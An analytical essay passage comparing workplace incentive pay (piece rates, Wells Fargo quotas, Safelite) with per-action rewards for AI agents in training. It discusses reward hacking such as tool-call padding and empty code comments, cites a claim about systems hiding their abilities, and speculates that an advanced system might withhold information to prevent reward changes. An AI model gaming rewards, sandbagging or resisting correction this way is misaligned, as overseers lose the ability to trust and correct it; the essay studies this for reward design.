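Rewarding use is difficult because an agent can cite a page without relying on it, much as Wells Fargo's staff could arrange a token bill payment. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rewards acquiring information instead. Each training question comes with a list of the evidence the agent needs, and only the first call aimed at each piece earns credit. The software counts a later call for the same piece as a duplicate and a call that matches nothing on the list as a miss. In the padding condition, the bonus for repeating a call is therefore zero. A second language model judges the matches, so a call that only appears relevant could still earn credit.

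Gain-sharing corresponds to an outcome reward, except that a firm has to divide its bonus pool among workers. In a plant with 100 workers and equal shares, a worker whose extra effort adds $100 to the pool gets $1 of it. A training reward doesn't have to be divided, so a developer can credit every step with the whole result. This avoids the weak individual incentive of a shared pool, but useless steps still receive full credit.

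The remaining fix is to weaken the incentive. A firm can do this by paying for time instead of output, and a developer can cap, fade out or drop the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom began their article by asking why employment contracts so often specify fixed wages when the theory of the time suggested that firms should reward performance. Their answer, the multitask argument, also explains why a developer might choose not to reward an action that is easy to count.

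### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

The economics of contracts generalizes the comparison between pay and training rewards. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts can't do this, because people fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too costly to write down, and can't prove to a court what happened in others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. They conclude that a mismatch between the reward and what people want is routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for it.

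An example from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy shows padding clearly. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work. Every repair may be flawless, so inspecting the finished work would reveal nothing wrong, and the garage can't easily measure whether the diagnosis was honest. Similarly, a developer who checks only that a tool call ran without error can't tell whether the call was needed.

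Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the multitask argument to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. It may then be best to reward quick arrival less strongly than the designer could, and in some cases the designer should leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether.

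Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main point is about how people deal with gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A person walks round the vase, although the contract doesn't mention it, because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing future work, or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They call the missing rules implied terms, and argue that AI systems will need some way to learn these terms from the surrounding community and give them weight.

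A researcher paid for each source she consults would probably understand that opening blank pages doesn't count. The model in the DeepEyesV2 pilot had no such understanding. It was rewarded for writing blocks of code, and it filled them with comments. Unstated rules don't reliably prevent padding among people either. Wells Fargo's bankers knew that customers didn't want accounts they had never asked for, but in many branches they opened them anyway to meet the sales quota.

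*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* predicts that the gaps widen as an agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, T tools create at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality. With α = 0.2, ten tools create 19 aspects and 100 tools create 1,090. A developer who adds one check per tool would cover 53 per cent of them in the first case and 9 per cent in the second.

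This calculation weights every interaction equally, which probably exaggerates the problem for questions with a checkable answer. A mistake in passing data from one tool to another often shows up as a wrong answer, even without a separate check. The paper responds that a single overall score can push the agent in only one direction, but that matters less when the direction is toward the right answer. The prediction is more worrying for reports and other open-ended work, where no single score captures most of what the developer wants. The paper suggests testing the prediction by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the quality of work that the reward doesn't cover, but it doesn't report such a test.

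### Objections to the comparison

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. Whether their theory applies to AI is disputed. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that AI agents have incentive problems similar to people's, and gives the example of systems that hide their abilities to avoid pursuing a user's goal.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, presents a more sceptical view of performance pay for AI agents. Such pay works by appealing to self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A developer could build self-interest into an agent, but the agent would then care about its own resources and have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

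The objection has force against paying a finished AI agent like an employee, but much less against comparing piece rates with training rewards. A per-action bonus changes the model's parameters, and the padding condition requires only that training makes higher-reward behaviour more likely, whether or not the model wants the reward.

*Governing AI Agents* also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents fail when they lack competence, not motivation. Several of the agent cases support this, including Fan and colleagues' desktop agent, which made more calls to earn its bonus but did not use them well. Zeng and colleagues found that models overuse tools partly because they misjudge what they already know. Training the models to recognize the limits of their knowledge cut tool use by 82.8 per cent and improved accuracy, without any penalty per call. When an agent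 lacks skill, developers should first try worked examples or better training questions, since adjusting the bonus will probably do little.

A third objection is that economic models of delegation depend heavily on their assumptions. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nearly all of them assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. The essay reports that an extensive search, which included asking specialists in contract theory, found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The essay is about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but its point about unknown actions also applies to padding, because a developer who hasn't thought of placeholder comments can't account for them when calculating what a bonus will encourage.

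The economist Robin Hanson replied that the same complaint applies to any theory, since every theory rests on assumptions. Real employers are also unaware of much that their workers could do, and economists' models still help to explain what happens. For per-action bonuses, Hanson's reply seems largely right about the direction of the effect and less so about its size. The multitask argument correctly predicts that effort moves towards whatever earns a reward, but it can't predict that a model will write 140 empty steps.

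### How workers differ from models in training

A worker who speeds up gets tired, so at some point another unit is no longer worth the piece rate. A model doesn't tire, so another call is no burden to it unless the developer penalizes calls. This makes padding a greater danger with agents than with workers. The weak response of Fujian's piece-rate workers to a new bonus is also little reassurance for developers, because Hong and colleagues' explanation relied on extra effort getting harder for workers.

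An agent is limited by its allowance of calls. *CARE-PO* examined 221 attempts by two Qwen models at GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The agents could have skipped 68 per cent of their calls without losing the chain of evidence behind the answer. When an agent got stuck repeating calls, it often used up its allowance and could not answer. Padding can therefore look harmless for many calls before the agent suddenly fails, whereas a tired worker slows down gradually.

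People can also choose their employer, and half of Safelite's gain came from a shift to more productive workers. A bonus in training doesn't attract a better model, so the fairer comparison is with the gain for individual installers, about 20 per cent. Even that is a poor guide to how a bonus will affect a model, which may start out unable to use the tool at all.

Many people care about their work, and an employer who offers a fixed wage relies on this. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, the effect of such commitment appears in a distortion index:

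- for something the reward measures: g × (r / w) + (1 − g)
- for something it does not: 1 − g

Here r is the reward's weight on an aspect of quality, and w is that aspect's true value. The number g, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose a bonus rewards tool calls at twice their true value. With g at 0.8, the index is 1.8 for calls and 0.2 for unmeasured care, so effort shifts strongly towards calls. With g at 0.2, the figures are 1.2 and 0.8, and the same bonus does much less damage. This fits the Shenzhen experiment, where students who found the job meaningful made fewer errors.

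The case for a flat wage, with no bonus per action, is stronger for a model already trained on good examples, such as the final DeepEyesV2 model, than for one that has never learned to use a tool well. Safelite also used pressure from co-workers, which has no obvious equivalent in agent training because disapproval affects a model only if the developer turns it into a lower reward.

Workers also look ahead, which gave people at Big Foot a reason to hide faster methods. Ordinary training uses only rewards that rollouts have already received, so the model won't have held back in anticipation when a developer cuts or fades a bonus. This strengthens the case for temporary bonuses, which workers would resist, and lets a developer correct a bonus as soon as padding appears.

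That advantage may not last. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a more advanced system might predict a change to its reward and withhold information to prevent it. If a model did behave that way, the experience of Big Foot would become more relevant, and developers would have to be more careful about when and how they changed a reward.

An agent in training also tries far more behaviours than any one worker could. Hong, Zhao and colleagues found that their final model learned to open web pages through its code, although none of its worked examples did so. An agent can discover ways round a check in the same way. Suppose each new form of padding has a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection, independently of the others. After 300 forms, the chance that at least one has escaped is 95 per cent, and training will then reinforce the form that escaped. Wells Fargo's bankers also found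 a way round each new condition, but it took many people several years to discover and spread these methods.

This makes the warnings from quotas more serious for agents than for workers. The envelope packers' greater care is no reassurance about agents, because it depended on the packers' beliefs about checks. A check in training has to work against padding that nobody has seen before, and a developer has to keep reading rollouts, because they can learn little about new forms of padding from how often old ones appear.

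The last difference helps the developer, because software can save a model's state just before a call and continue from it in several ways to see what would have happened otherwise. Nobody could do the same with a Safelite installer about to pick up a tool. CounterCredit uses saved states in this way for image crops. *TACO* (2026) uses a simpler version, comparing the model's answers before and after a call. A call scores above zero only if it corrects a wrong answer, and below zero if it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

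Even one such comparison improves on an outcome reward. Peng and colleagues applied different reward rules to the same set of rollouts, and 42 to 50 per cent of the calls that TACO's rule rewarded were both needed and used. With an outcome reward, the share on the V* test was 12.8 per cent, barely more than the 11.8 per cent among all calls. But TACO compares the whole branch that follows a call, including the extra reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the image itself mattered. On V*, 19.4 per cent of its rewards went to calls where a random patch would have helped as much.

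Chance can also distort a replay, since a model may answer differently the second time. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) compares two choices under the same random draws, so that any difference in the result comes from the choice. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) replays a group of models' work with and without a request for information, and accounts for the resources the request takes. It uses the results to improve the models' instructions instead of their parameters.

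Replay therefore makes pay for use much more practical for agents than it was for bankers, though not for every tool. The method in *Same Luck, Different Choice* requires tools that always return the same result or whose results the software has stored. A live web page may change between two attempts, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Developers can train in a simulated environment instead, but the model may then behave differently with real tools, as GPT-5.4 did with its calculator hacking.

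*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* suggests that economists could use AI agents to test theories of pay, because a researcher can set the reward exactly and repeat the experiment. Repeated runs differ more than the paper implies. CounterCredit's accuracy on V* varied by 1.6 percentage points across three training runs with the same reward, and many of the agent results in the table come from a single run. Still, comparing two runs that differ only in the reward can isolate its effect, which is impossible with Big Foot's records.
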